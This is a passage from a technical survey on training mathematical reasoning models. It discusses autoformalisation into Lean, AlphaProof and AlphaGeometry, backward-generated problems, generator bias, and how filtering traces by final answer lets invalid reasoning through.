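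Tao's versions have longer prompts as well as unfamiliar definitions, and the gap in scores between the two forms grows with the number of local definitions. On the 35 exercises that need no local definitions, the specialised provers average 67.14% in Tao's form and 68.10% in Mathlib's. On the 34 that need ten or more, they average 6.37% in Tao's form and 53.43% in Mathlib's.

Some of Tao's versions also require longer proofs. One exercise concerns a property P of natural numbers such that P(m + 1) always implies P(m). The prover must show that if P(n) holds, then P(m) holds for every m ≤ n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's definitions and in none on the equivalent statement with Tao's. Tao's version defines the natural numbers, addition and order afresh, so a person or a model first has to prove basic facts about them that Mathlib supplies. The prompts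 include only what Lean needs to understand the statement, so they may leave out helpful results from earlier in the textbook.

Taylor and colleagues also removed the definitions from the prompts, and all the specialised provers did worse. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fell from 49.33% to 30.00%. This suggests that the provers make some use of the definitions, because removing them should have helped if long prompts were merely distracting. Adding irrelevant definitions to the Mathlib prompts would be a cleaner test of whether length itself hurts performance.

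The 64 exercises on set theory account for 83% of the specialised provers' total drop, and the average drop on the other 86 is only about 8 points. On the set theory exercises with Tao's definitions, GPT-5.1 solved 41 with 8 attempts at each, while Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 25 with 128 attempts at each. Both had the same definitions in the prompt, so missing lemmas and long prompts cannot fully explain the specialised prover's failures. Narrow training on Mathlib probably contributes, though GPT-5.1 is also a much more powerful general model.

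Theorems are not always easier for a model to prove in Mathlib's form. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved the squeeze theorem, which finds the limit of a function trapped between two others, in 2 of 128 attempts with ε and δ, but never with filters, the form Mathlib uses.

These models all date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. The agents that formalised the classification of finite simple groups must have handled many definitions that Mathlib lacks. TaoBench is better evidence of how training on Mathlib affects a relatively small prover.

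In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness without changing the definitions. They altered the problems in MiniF2F, a standard set of competition and undergraduate problems in Lean, and every prover they tested became less accurate. Some of the changes made a problem more general, so part of the drop in accuracy may be because the problems were harder.

### AlphaProof and translated problems

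Far more mathematics exists in ordinary language than in Lean. *Autoformalisation* is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. To train a prover, developers can translate only the problems, because the prover can search for proofs and Lean can check them.

AlphaProof still began with library proofs. Hubert and colleagues report that, after pretraining on 300 billion tokens, its network was trained on 300,000 state–tactic pairs from Mathlib. Tactics in this stage were limited to 64 tokens each, so together they contained fewer than 20 million tokens, less than 1/15,000 of the pretraining data.

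The developers then fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemini model to translate problems into Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports around one million original problems. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the published paper, reports 80 million formal statements, or about 80 for each problem.

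AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements by searching over tactics, and it trained on the proofs that Lean accepted. Its settings show how it divided its effort:

- Half of the attempts aimed to disprove the statement.
- A first attempt had 250 simulations, or search steps. Each failure raised this budget by 17%, to a maximum of 16,000, which a statement would reach after 27 failures.
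- Statements at the edge of the system's ability had full weight in the choice of what to try next. Those it had neither proved nor disproved had a tenth of that weight, those it proved reliably a thousandth, and those it had disproved none.
- Mathlib examples remained 10% of the training data. The rest came from a store of up to 60 million state–tactic pairs from AlphaProof's own proofs, 200 times as many as the Mathlib extract contained.

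AlphaProof learned its first usable tactics from Mathlib and got most of its later examples from its own search. The initial tactics keep reinforcement learning from stalling, as it does when a model never succeeds. The search also exposes the system to false statements and dead ends, which Mathlib lacks.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system trained on generated geometry proofs, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point below the gold-medal threshold, though some solutions took up to three days.

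Smaller projects follow the same plan. NanoProof first trained on about 258,000 steps from LeanTree and then practised on 96,967 translated statements. It proved 50.8% of the problems in MiniF2F's test set, with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. Leang and colleagues translated problems from existing collections and had an existing prover write the proofs, which gave them about 800,000 examples that Lean had accepted. They then created variants of these and had their own model write the proofs, without running Lean on each one. Lean accepted 87.8% of a random sample of 2,000, so a proof in a formal language is a reliable training example only if someone has run the checker on it.

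### When the translation changes the problem

Lean can check whether a translated statement makes grammatical sense, but not whether it means the same as the original. Take the question "What is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198?" A careless translation might be

```lean
∃ d : ℕ, d ∣ 252 ∧ d ∣ 198
```

which asks only for some common divisor. The number 1 is enough to prove it. Lean is right to accept this proof, but the proof does not answer the question. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, therefore advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if AI writes the proofs.

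Mistakes in translating problems into formal statements may do little harm in training. A proof of the wrong statement is still valid and can teach a model which tactics work in which states. If the mistake makes the statement false, AlphaProof can learn from disproving it and then stop working on it. Mistranslation can still waste training, for example by making a hard problem trivial. But a proof of a mistranslated problem is useless to someone who wants the original problem solved. Google DeepMind let a model translate the training problems and had people translate the six IMO problems.

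Questions that ask for an answer cause a further difficulty, because a Lean theorem has to assert something. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compare three ways around it. The translator can put the answer into the statement, as in `Nat.gcd 252 198 = 18`, but must then know the answer already. It can leave a gap in a definition for the prover to fill, but automated provers normally may not edit the problem. Or it can assert that an answer exists:

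```lean
∃ x : ℕ, x = Nat.gcd 252 198
```

This statement is faithful in a sense, but a prover can satisfy it by giving `Nat.gcd 252 198` as x, without finding 18. Hirtz and colleagues found that simpler translation systems often guessed an answer and wrote it into the statement. The leakage rate was 70.9% for those systems and 2.7% for their own system, Sage.

Models that translate problems into Lean now write code that compiles much more reliably than it preserves the problem's meaning. *MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested translation models on six benchmarks, with eight attempts at each problem. Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B produced at least one attempt that compiled for 73.2% of problems on average, but at least one that also passed a check of its meaning for only 34.4%. The paper's own model reached 88.1% and 72.4%. The gap was far wider on a combinatorics benchmark, where Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B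 scored 95% and 16%, and the paper's model 93% and 47%.

If developers discard translations that fail such a check, combinatorics will make up a smaller share of the training data than of the original problems. AlphaProof was also weakest in combinatorics. With its largest computing budget, it solved 20.3% of the combinatorics problems in a set of past IMO problems, against 72.6% of the algebra problems. These figures don't show whether poor translation was the cause.

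TaoBench had to translate in the other direction, from Tao's Lean definitions to Mathlib's. With a simple prompt, about 60% of GPT-5.1's translations were valid Lean, and far fewer meant the same as the original. Web access raised the share that compiled to about 90%. TaoBench then added a loop that sent failed translations back for another attempt. The loop recorded 79 compilation errors and 154 failed equivalence checks, so preserving the meaning was harder than getting the code to compile. People experienced in Lean reviewed the results. The paper's main text reports 33 problems with the translations, while its appendix reports 11 translations that needed correction, 31 that differed slightly but acceptably, and 108 that were fully equivalent.

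Expert translation is also slow. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalise a recent theorem by Peter Scholze. A team of expert mathematicians took a month to translate just the statement of its key intermediate theorem.

Developers therefore use models to check whether a translation keeps the original meaning. Leang and colleagues had a model translate each Lean statement back into ordinary language and discarded those that didn't match the original. Sage and MathForm compare the Lean code with the original directly and use the resulting criticism to repair it. On one set of competition problems, Sage produced a statement within four attempts that compiled and passed a meaning check for 73.3% of problems, compared with 42.0% for an earlier fine-tuned translator. Repairs produced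 31% of MathForm's roughly 367,000 accepted translations.

Pu and colleagues left the record of these repairs out of the training data because they considered its errors and failed attempts unsuitable as examples. Instead, they gave a model the problem and the accepted translation and asked it to write a clean analysis leading from one to the other. The resulting traces may be valid, but like polished library proofs, they leave out the search that led to the result.

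These checks rest on a model's judgement, which is weaker than Lean's guarantee about proofs. Gießing and colleagues measured how well a model could match theorems in Mathlib to statements in the Stacks Project, an online textbook of algebraic geometry. They reviewed 108 matches that the model had called exact and found 103 correct. The model was less reliable when the two versions differed in form. In an earlier test against links that Mathlib's contributors had made, its verdict of "equivalent" agreed with those links only 64.2% of the time, although some disagreements may be due to links the contributors had not added.

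## What happens when a program generates the problem and its proof together?

A program that generates a problem and its proof together needs no translator and doesn't have to search for the proof. Unless the program has a bug, each proof is valid by construction, and the program can generate millions of them. But the program's design determines which problems the model trains on.

### Starting from the solution

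*Backward generation* picks a solution first and then derives the problem it solves. This helps when one direction is much easier than the other, as in calculus, where differentiating a function is mechanical but integrating one can be very hard. Some functions, such as exp(x²), have integrals that can't be written in terms of elementary functions.

In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019), Lample and Charton generated 40 million integration problems together with their answers. Their program draws a random function, such as x² sin x, and differentiates it to get 2x sin x + x² cos x. It stores the derivative as the problem and the original function as the answer. A verifier can check any proposed answer by differentiating it, so the answer needs no separate proof.

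Amit and colleagues also suggest a use in cryptography. Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a public channel, needs a large prime p and the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring a large number is hard, so the program starts with the factors. It multiplies some primes, adds 1 and tests whether the result is prime. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31 is prime, so the program stores 31 with the certificate (2, 3, 5). If the result is not prime, as with 2 × 2 × 5 + 1 = 21, the program tries again.

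The factors of 30 make it easy to prove that 31 is prime. The checker looks for a number g such that g³⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by 31, while g¹⁵, g¹⁰ and g⁶ do not. These three exponents are 30 divided by each of its prime factors. The number 3 works, since 3¹⁵, 3¹⁰ and 3⁶ leave remainders 30, 25 and 16. This proves that 31 is prime because such a number exists only when the modulus is prime.

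Suppose the generator builds p − 1 by multiplying only 2s, 3s and 5s. It never produces 23, because 22 = 2 × 11. It can produce 14 of the 25 primes below 100 but only 34 of the 168 below 1,000. Every example is correct, but the training data contains no certificate for most three-digit primes. The primes it does produce are also unsuitable for Diffie–Hellman, which is insecure when p − 1 has only small factors.

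Amit and colleagues note that backward generation supports their training method if the generated problems have the same distribution as the ones users will ask. For primes, they cite a 2003 algorithm by Adam Kalai that avoids the bias exactly by drawing a uniformly random number together with its prime factors. With a limit of 30, it draws a number from 1 to 30, then one from 1 to that number, and so on until it reaches 1. Then it multiplies the primes among the draws. If the product exceeds 30, the algorithm starts again. Otherwise, it keeps the product with probability equal to the product divided by 30, and starts again if it doesn't keep it. For example, the draws 11, 4, 2 and 1 give 22, which is kept with probability 22/30. This makes every number from 1 to 30 equally likely. Most kinds of problem have no such algorithm, and often nobody knows what distribution to aim for.

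### How much the choice of generator matters

Lample and Charton compared backward generation with two other generators. The *forward* generator draws a random function, tries to integrate it with SymPy, a computer algebra system, and discards the function if SymPy can't integrate it.

The third generator uses integration by parts. If f and g are the derivatives of F and G, then

$$\int Fg = FG - \int fG,$$

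so a known integral of fG gives the integral of Fg. With F = x and G = sin x, for instance, the known integral of sin x gives ∫ x cos x = x sin x + cos x.

They tested models on new problems from each generator, and counted a problem as solved if any of 50 guesses was right:

| Training data | Forward problems | Backward problems | By-parts problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
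| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

A model that solves nearly every backward problem therefore solves barely a quarter of the forward ones. Lample and Charton explain this by the lengths of the expressions. Backward problems average 70 tokens and their solutions 21, while forward problems average 19 tokens and their solutions 50. The backward-trained model learns that integration shortens expressions, which is usually false for forward problems. It fails on simple functions such as x⁵ sin x. Even the integral of x³ sin x is

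$$-x^3\cos x + 3x^2\sin x + 6x\cos x - 6\sin x,$$

and a backward generator produces the problem x³ sin x only if it happens to draw exactly this long expression.

Length may be only part of the explanation. The forward data contain only functions that SymPy can integrate, and SymPy solved 30% of the backward test problems. Still, the forward-trained model integrated some functions that SymPy could not.

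Adding by-parts examples raised the backward-trained model's score on forward problems from 27.5% to 56.1%, although it had still seen no forward examples. The later rise to 94.3% is weaker evidence because the training data then included forward problems. In *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*, Barket, England and Gerhard (2023) doubt that mixing removes the bias, since the model may just learn the patterns of every generator in the mixture.

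They also cite Piotrowski and colleagues' analysis of how similar the training and test problems were. When all coefficients were replaced with a placeholder, only 35% of the forward data, 75% of the backward data and 24% of the by-parts data were unique. Some of the near-perfect scores in the table may therefore come from problems that differ from training examples only in their numbers.

### Hiding the solution from the model

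Backward generation can also leave the solution visible in the problem. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, give the example of a polynomial built from its roots 3, 5 and 7:

$$2(X^2+1)(X-3)(X-5)(X-7).$$

A model trained on polynomials in factored form can read off the roots without solving anything. If the program multiplies out the brackets, the model gets 2X⁵ − 30X⁴ + 144X³ − 240X² + 142X − 210, which doesn't show the roots.

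A *Lyapunov function* V proves that a system of differential equations is stable. It resembles energy in that it is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and never increases as the system moves. No general method exists for finding one.

To build a problem backwards, take V = x² + y². Its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, is (2x, 2y). The simplest system with this V moves straight downhill:

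$$\dot{x} = -2x, \qquad \dot{y} = -2y.$$

But a model can recover V from these equations by integrating them, which is a much easier problem than finding Lyapunov functions in general. The generator therefore adds motion at right angles to the gradient, which leaves V unchanged. Adding x times (−2y, 2x) gives

$$\dot{x} = -2x - 2xy, \qquad \dot{y} = -2y + 2x^2.$$

V still falls at a rate of 4x² + 4y², but this is now harder to see from the equations. The generator also rescales the downhill motion by random amounts and simplifies the result to hide traces of the construction.

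Alfarano and colleagues trained a model on a million polynomial systems generated backwards. The model was allowed 50 guesses and solved essentially all new systems from the same generator. It also solved 73% of random systems for which a conventional solver had found a Lyapunov function. A model that had only learned to reverse the generator would have scored close to zero on the random systems.

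The same model scored only 35% on a related forward test set. The problems in this set required *barrier functions*, which may be zero away from the equilibrium. Adding 300 examples of this kind to the million training examples raised the score to 89%. Some of the gain probably came from learning the looser definition, but accuracy on the ordinary forward set also rose, from 73% to 83%. Where developers can solve even a few problems forwards, including them in training takes little extra work.

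The mixed model also found Lyapunov functions for 10.1% of random polynomial systems with two to five equations, compared with 2.1% for the best earlier tool tested. Nobody knows how many of these systems are stable, so it is hard to judge how good 10.1% is. With a ten-minute limit, the verifier failed to confirm 10.4% of the functions known to be correct for polynomial systems, and with an hour it still failed on 4.7%. Alfarano and colleagues count these failures as wrong answers.

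### Cutting theorems out of random deductions

AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's first olympiad geometry system, learned from proofs that a program found without choosing a theorem in advance. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe the process:

1. The program draws a random figure, adding one object at a time so that the premises cannot contradict each other.
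2. A deduction engine derives every fact it can from the premises. It uses geometric rules and algebra on angles, ratios and distances, and records which earlier facts each new one depends on.
3. The program picks a derived fact and traces its dependencies back to the premises. The chosen fact becomes the theorem, the premises it needed become the assumptions, and the deductions in between become the proof.

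Many geometry proofs need an *auxiliary construction*, a point or line that the problem does not mention. Suppose the random figure contains a triangle ABC with AB = AC, and the midpoint D of BC. The engine can derive that the angles at B and C are equal, because triangles ABD and ACD have the same side lengths. The proof uses D, but the theorem can be stated without it, so the program moves D from the assumptions into the proof as the step "let D be the midpoint of BC".

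The deduction engine cannot take this step because it derives facts only about points already in the figure, but the language model can learn it from examples. To avoid teaching unnecessary constructions, the program leaves out each subset of the auxiliary points in turn and reruns the engine to see whether the proof still works.

Trinh and colleagues sampled nearly a billion sets of premises. After 72 hours on 100,000 processors, they had about 500 million proofs, of which 100 million were unique and 9 million contained an auxiliary construction. They trained a language model on all 100 million and then again on the 9 million. To solve a problem, the model proposes constructions and the engine deduces what follows.

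AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, none of which appeared in its training data. The engine alone solved 14. Without the first round of training on all the proofs, the system solved 21, so learning to imitate plain deductions made the model better at choosing constructions.

AlphaGeometry succeeded even though the generated theorems differ a good deal from olympiad problems. Most lack the symmetry that people like, and only about 0.05% of their proofs are longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof for the test problems. The division of labour probably helps, because the model only has to supply a useful point and the engine handles the long deductions.

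The program's design still limits which problems it can handle. AlphaGeometry's language could express only 75% of the olympiad's geometry problems, even after Trinh and colleagues excluded combinatorial ones. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the language to cover moving objects and linear equations of angles, ratios and distances. The new system outperformed an average gold medallist in geometry.

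Wei, Sun and Wang (2024), in *Proving Olympiad Algebraic Inequalities without Human Demonstrations*, applied forward deduction to inequalities. Their program generated 191,643 theorems in eight hours on 32 processors, and the resulting system solved 10 of 20 olympiad-level problems. The program starts from expressions that stay the same when the variables rotate, a symmetry common in competition problems, so some human taste is built into it. It also limits the number of steps, because long chains of inequalities can lead to trivial theorems. A city's mathematical olympiad used one of the generated theorems as a problem.

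### Learning the generator's habits

Amit and colleagues acknowledge that backward generation biases the training data towards the generator's design. A model may then learn patterns in how the program constructs problems rather than a way of reasoning that works on other problems. They recommend using diverse generators and testing on problems from other sources.

Zhang, Li and colleagues demonstrated this danger with simple logic puzzles in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). Each puzzle lists some facts and if-then rules and asks whether a statement follows. For example, given facts B and C and the rules "if A and B, then D" and "if B, then E", E follows but D does not.

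Two generators produce the logic puzzles. One draws facts and rules at random and then works out which statements follow. The other first labels each statement true or false and then draws facts and rules that fit those labels. Either can produce every possible puzzle, so a model that had learned the logic should do equally well on both.

BERT, a language model from 2018, did worse on puzzles from a generator it had not been trained on. After training on rules-first puzzles, it correctly answered 95.5% of new six-step rules-first puzzles but only 57.3% of six-step labels-first ones. After training on labels-first puzzles, it scored 99.0% on six-step labels-first puzzles and 69.2% on six-step rules-first ones. On two-step rules-first puzzles it scored 53.0%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. After training on both kinds, it scored 95.6% on a mixture of six-step puzzles. Zhang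 and colleagues then changed the labels-first generator slightly, so that statements had more alternative proofs, and the score fell to 55.2%.

Zhang and colleagues set BERT's parameters by hand so that it applied the rules step by step, and this version solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. The network was therefore large enough for the task, but training led it to rely on statistical clues that worked on the training data. One clue is the number of rules, since more statements follow when a puzzle has more rules. In the rules-first data, the answer is "true" well over half the time once there are more than 40 rules. Balancing the data can remove this clue, but others remain, and removing all of them at once is impractical.

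These puzzles ask only for "true" or "false", so a model can score better by guessing well. A model that must also supply a proof cannot satisfy a sound verifier just by counting the rules. In the integration experiment, where the verifier checked every answer, the bias showed up as problems the model failed to solve.

### More generators and natural problems

Researchers have since combined more generators. In *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines*, Barket, England and colleagues (2024) drew 1.5 million integration problems in equal parts from six generators. Their models predict with 93 to 99% accuracy which integration methods in Maple, a computer algebra system, will work on a problem. But the test problems came from the same six generators, so these scores do not show how well the models would do on other integrals.

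Existing collections of integrals provide better tests. The 2023 paper on integrable expressions describes 8,174 suitable integrals in Maple's own test suite, which grew partly out of users' bug reports and requests. Another collection, compiled for the integration program Rubi, has 72,000 problems, many from textbooks and papers. Both collections are too small to train a large model from scratch but large enough to test one.

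The best recent evidence on natural problems comes from a study of questions in ordinary language, *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026). It used four generators, each with 10,000 training problems. One creates small fictional worlds of 25 people, with an encyclopedia-style article about each person, and generates questions such as who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching. Another builds a random chain of arithmetic and turns it into a school word problem, much as the generator iGSM does. The other two produce family-tree questions and puzzles about truth-tellers and liars.

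Kabra and colleagues trained four models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, by RLVR on the final answers alone. They tested the models on five sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages supplied in the prompt, most of them from Wikipedia. Training on the invented problems improved performance on all five sets. The smallest model gained the most, and its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose by 56 to 131%. Real questions of the same kind were still better training data.

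The models' traces on real questions also contained more correct intermediate answers as training went on, although the reward did not depend on the steps. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning on the generators' own solution traces improved performance on the generated problems but not on the real ones. In this experiment, the generated problems were more useful than the generated traces. But the comparison changes both the source of the traces and the training method, so it doesn't show whether the traces' rigid wording or imitation itself prevented the improvement from transferring.

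## What does keeping only the traces with right answers select for?

Many problems come with a known answer but no written solution. For these, a developer can use *rejection sampling*, which means drawing many traces from a model, keeping those that pass a check, and training on them. Checking only the final answer requires neither human solutions nor a formal language, but it doesn't verify the steps.

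### The loop

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an influential early version. It starts with a pretrained model, a set of problems with answers, and about ten worked examples for the prompt.

1. The current model writes a trace and an answer for every problem.
2. A program keeps the traces whose answers match the key.
3. For each problem that the model got wrong, the program adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model tries again. If the new trace ends in the right answer, the program stores it without the hint.
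4. The developer fine-tunes the original pretrained model on all the stored traces.
5. The new model goes back to step 1, until accuracy stops rising.

Steps 1 and 2 approximate reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Zelikman and colleagues tested the loop on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. The loop produced a score of 68.8% without the hints from step 3 and 72.5% with them.

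Later recipes use the same filter at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* sampled several traces per problem from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and kept about 600,000 with correct answers. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the output against a reference when a simple rule could not compare the answers. Because the raw output was sometimes chaotic, *DeepSeek-R1* also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. These rules make the traces easier to read, but a readable trace can still contain invalid reasoning. About 63% of the reasoning examples are mathematics, 34% are code, and about 3% are other science and logic puzzles. According to Lambert, Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed the DeepSeek recipe.

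### How many invalid traces survive

Suppose that a fraction $v$ of a model's traces are valid and that valid traces always give the right answer. An invalid trace gives the right answer with probability $g$. Out of $N$ traces, the filter then keeps $vN$ valid ones and $(1-v)gN$ invalid ones, so the share of invalid traces in the training data is

$$\frac{(1-v)g}{v + (1-v)g}.$$

For a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing gives $g = 0.25$. For a question with an open numerical answer, $g$ might be 0.02.

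| Valid traces, $v$ | Chance that an invalid trace is right, $g$ | Invalid before filtering | Invalid after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 80% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 20% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 20% | 0.5% |

The filter multiplies the ratio of invalid to valid traces by $g$. In the first row, the ratio falls from 4:1 to 1:1. A final-answer check therefore works worst when the model is weak and the answers are easy to guess.

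Zelikman and colleagues found that keeping traces with right answers can also keep bad reasoning. Their everyday questions had five options, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time, and simple word associations would raise this to about 30% without any reasoning. Some accepted traces just restated the question, in the form "the answer must be something with property P; this option has property P". In their addition problems, by contrast, faulty working almost always led to a wrong sum. They left open how to filter out bad reasoning when guesses often succeed.

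An invalid trace can reach the right answer by guessing, or because its error doesn't affect the result. In an example from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a trace adds 7 to the wrong quantity but still gets the right answer, because that quantity and the correct one are both 0.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined how common such errors are in 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 hard physics questions. All the questions required an exact answer, which makes lucky guesses rare. Physicists and AI models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained an error. The argument for the answer failed in only two of these. Of the other errors, eight were in a line of thought that was abandoned or later repaired,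 seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not change the requested answer.

In one of these two cases, the question asked whether a mute on a violin bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The model correctly answered "down" but gave the wrong reason, that the *amplitude* decreases. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

$g$ depends heavily on what counts as invalid. All 83 solutions with wrong answers contained an error, as did 24 with right answers. If any error makes a trace invalid, $g$ is 24 out of 107, or 22%, almost as high as the 25% for a four-option guess. If only a failed argument makes a trace invalid, just 2 solutions with right answers count. Assuming all 83 with wrong answers also count, $g$ is 2 out of 85, or 2.4%. These estimates are rough, because the human and AI reviews agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution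 contained an error. The reviewers also knew the right answers, which may have made errors easier to miss in solutions that reached them.

When weaker models answer multiple-choice questions, a larger share of their right answers probably come with wrong reasoning. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and had the model o4-mini judge the reasoning. The reasoning was correct less often than the answers were.

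The formula also assumes that the answer key is right. Of 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically meaningless. When the key is wrong, the filter discards every correct solution and keeps those that reach the same wrong answer.

### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and each succeeds with probability $p$, the filter keeps $np$ traces on average. A problem the model solves 90% of the time therefore contributes nine times as many traces as one it solves 10% of the time, and some hard problems contribute none.

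Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, measured how accepted traces were distributed across difficulty levels in part of MetaMathQA, a widely used dataset with solutions written by GPT-3.5. The original competition problems have five levels of difficulty, and the hardest level has the most problems. But 51.1% of the hardest problems had no accepted trace, and they supplied only 10.5% of the accepted traces.

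The obvious remedy is to make more attempts at hard problems. Tong and colleagues found that a specialised model with 7 billion parameters could reach the right answer at least once on 90% of a set of test problems in about 100 attempts at each. They built one dataset with up to 40 accepted traces for every problem, and another with more traces for harder problems, up to 192. Models trained on these datasets did better on average across six mathematics benchmarks than models trained on traces collected with the same number of attempts at every problem. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar scheme, with 2 attempts at every problem, 10 at those still unsolved, and then 100 at any that remain.

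But extra attempts also give invalid traces more chances to pass. Suppose every trace a model produces for a problem is invalid, but 2% of them reach the right answer. The chance that at least one passes the filter is 4% with 2 attempts and 87% with 100. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that a right answer does not guarantee correct reasoning, but they did not check the steps. Zelikman and colleagues had found that sampling more traces with more randomness produced many more right answers with wrong reasoning. On addition problems, the working that the model learned to write eventually became meaningless.

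Other evidence on selecting problems by difficulty is mixed. *AdaMame* (2026) made eight attempts at each problem and kept only problems with both right and wrong attempts. A small model trained on these problems with reinforcement learning reached 67.9% accuracy, compared with 59.8% when trained on randomly chosen problems. In *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), however, filtering fine-tuning data by difficulty made the model worse, which the paper attributes to less variety in the answers. The training methods may explain the difference. In reinforcement learning, a problem that the model always solves gives no signal, but in fine-tuning, a good trace for an easy problem can still teach the model something.

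### Repeated rounds can narrow the range of methods

Repeating the loop can also make a model's methods less varied. Suppose a model uses method A on 60% of problems and method B on 40%. Both methods are valid, but the model carries out A correctly 90% of the time and B only 60% of the time. Out of every 100 traces, the filter keeps 54 that use A and 24 that use B, so A's share rises to 69%. If each new model copies the mixture it was trained on and its skill at each method stays the same, A's share reaches 92% after five rounds. B's share falls because the model makes more mistakes with it, even though the method is valid, and problems that only B can solve gradually drop out of the training data.

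This is a simplified calculation, and direct measurements of the effect are hard to find. There is better evidence that repeated rounds stop helping. Zelikman and colleagues found that without hints, their loop eventually solved no new training problems, because it learns nothing from the ones it fails. *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?* (Jiang, 2026) describes similar trouble in work on two later systems. In experiments with the theorem-proving system STP, ordinary repeated filtering plateaued, and R-Zero, which also invents its own problems, got worse after several rounds. Either forgetting or a loss of variety could explain such results.

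### What the filter throws away

*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studies the traces that a final-answer check rejects, using repeated attempts by a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model at problems from a large collection. The model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost never solved about 18%.

The wrong answers followed two patterns. On some problems, the model usually succeeded and its few mistakes were all different, which suggests occasional slips. On others, it usually failed and repeated the same wrong answer, which suggests a misconception. In general, the model gave a greater variety of wrong answers on harder problems.

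Deng and colleagues then put some of these failures back into the training data. Each example contains one or more wrong attempts, each followed by a short prompt to reconsider, and then a trace with the right answer. Problems with frequent and varied errors contribute more wrong attempts. With 100,000 problems, this raised two models' average scores on six benchmarks by about 2 to 3 percentage points over training on the right-answer traces alone.

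The combined examples are also longer, so part of the gain might come from training on more text. The content of the errors seems to matter too. With the same average number of wrong attempts per example, models trained on attempts with different wrong answers scored 43.2% on a benchmark of competition problems, while those trained on repeats of the most common wrong answer scored 40.7%. A drawback is that the training loss also covers the wrong attempts, so the model learns to write mistakes as well as correct them.

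### Traces written with the answer in view

In step 3 of the STaR loop, which Zelikman and colleagues call *rationalisation*, the model retries problems it got wrong, this time with the correct answer marked in the prompt. In one of their examples, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The model writes that the answer should be a place where groceries go before checkout. The stored example leaves out the mark, so the training data look as if the reasoning had led to the answer.

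An ordinary trace $r$ comes from the distribution $p(r \mid x)$, where $x$ is the problem, and a hinted trace comes from $p(r \mid x, y)$, where $y$ is the answer. Knowing the answer can help a model find a valid route to it, but it also weakens the check, because the model can copy the answer at the end of any trace. So $g$ rises towards 1. At $g = 1$ the formula gives $1 - v$, the same share of invalid traces as before filtering. That share is probably high for these problems, since the model has just failed them.

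A model given a hint has the answer before it writes the first line, as does a model that has memorized a greatest common divisor and then writes out Euclid's algorithm. A hinted trace can therefore be a justification made after the fact.

In Zelikman and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of hints depended on the task. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from below 1% to 32% after one round with hints. Addition suits the method because each line of working follows a fixed pattern. But even in addition, faulty working was more likely to end in the right sum when the model had been given that sum. On school word problems, hints raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, and hinted traces covered 0.5% of the training problems.

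On the everyday questions, crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer the trained model's traces to human-written ones. Zelikman and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people, not as evidence of human-level reasoning. The workers ranked the traces by how well they justified the answer, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

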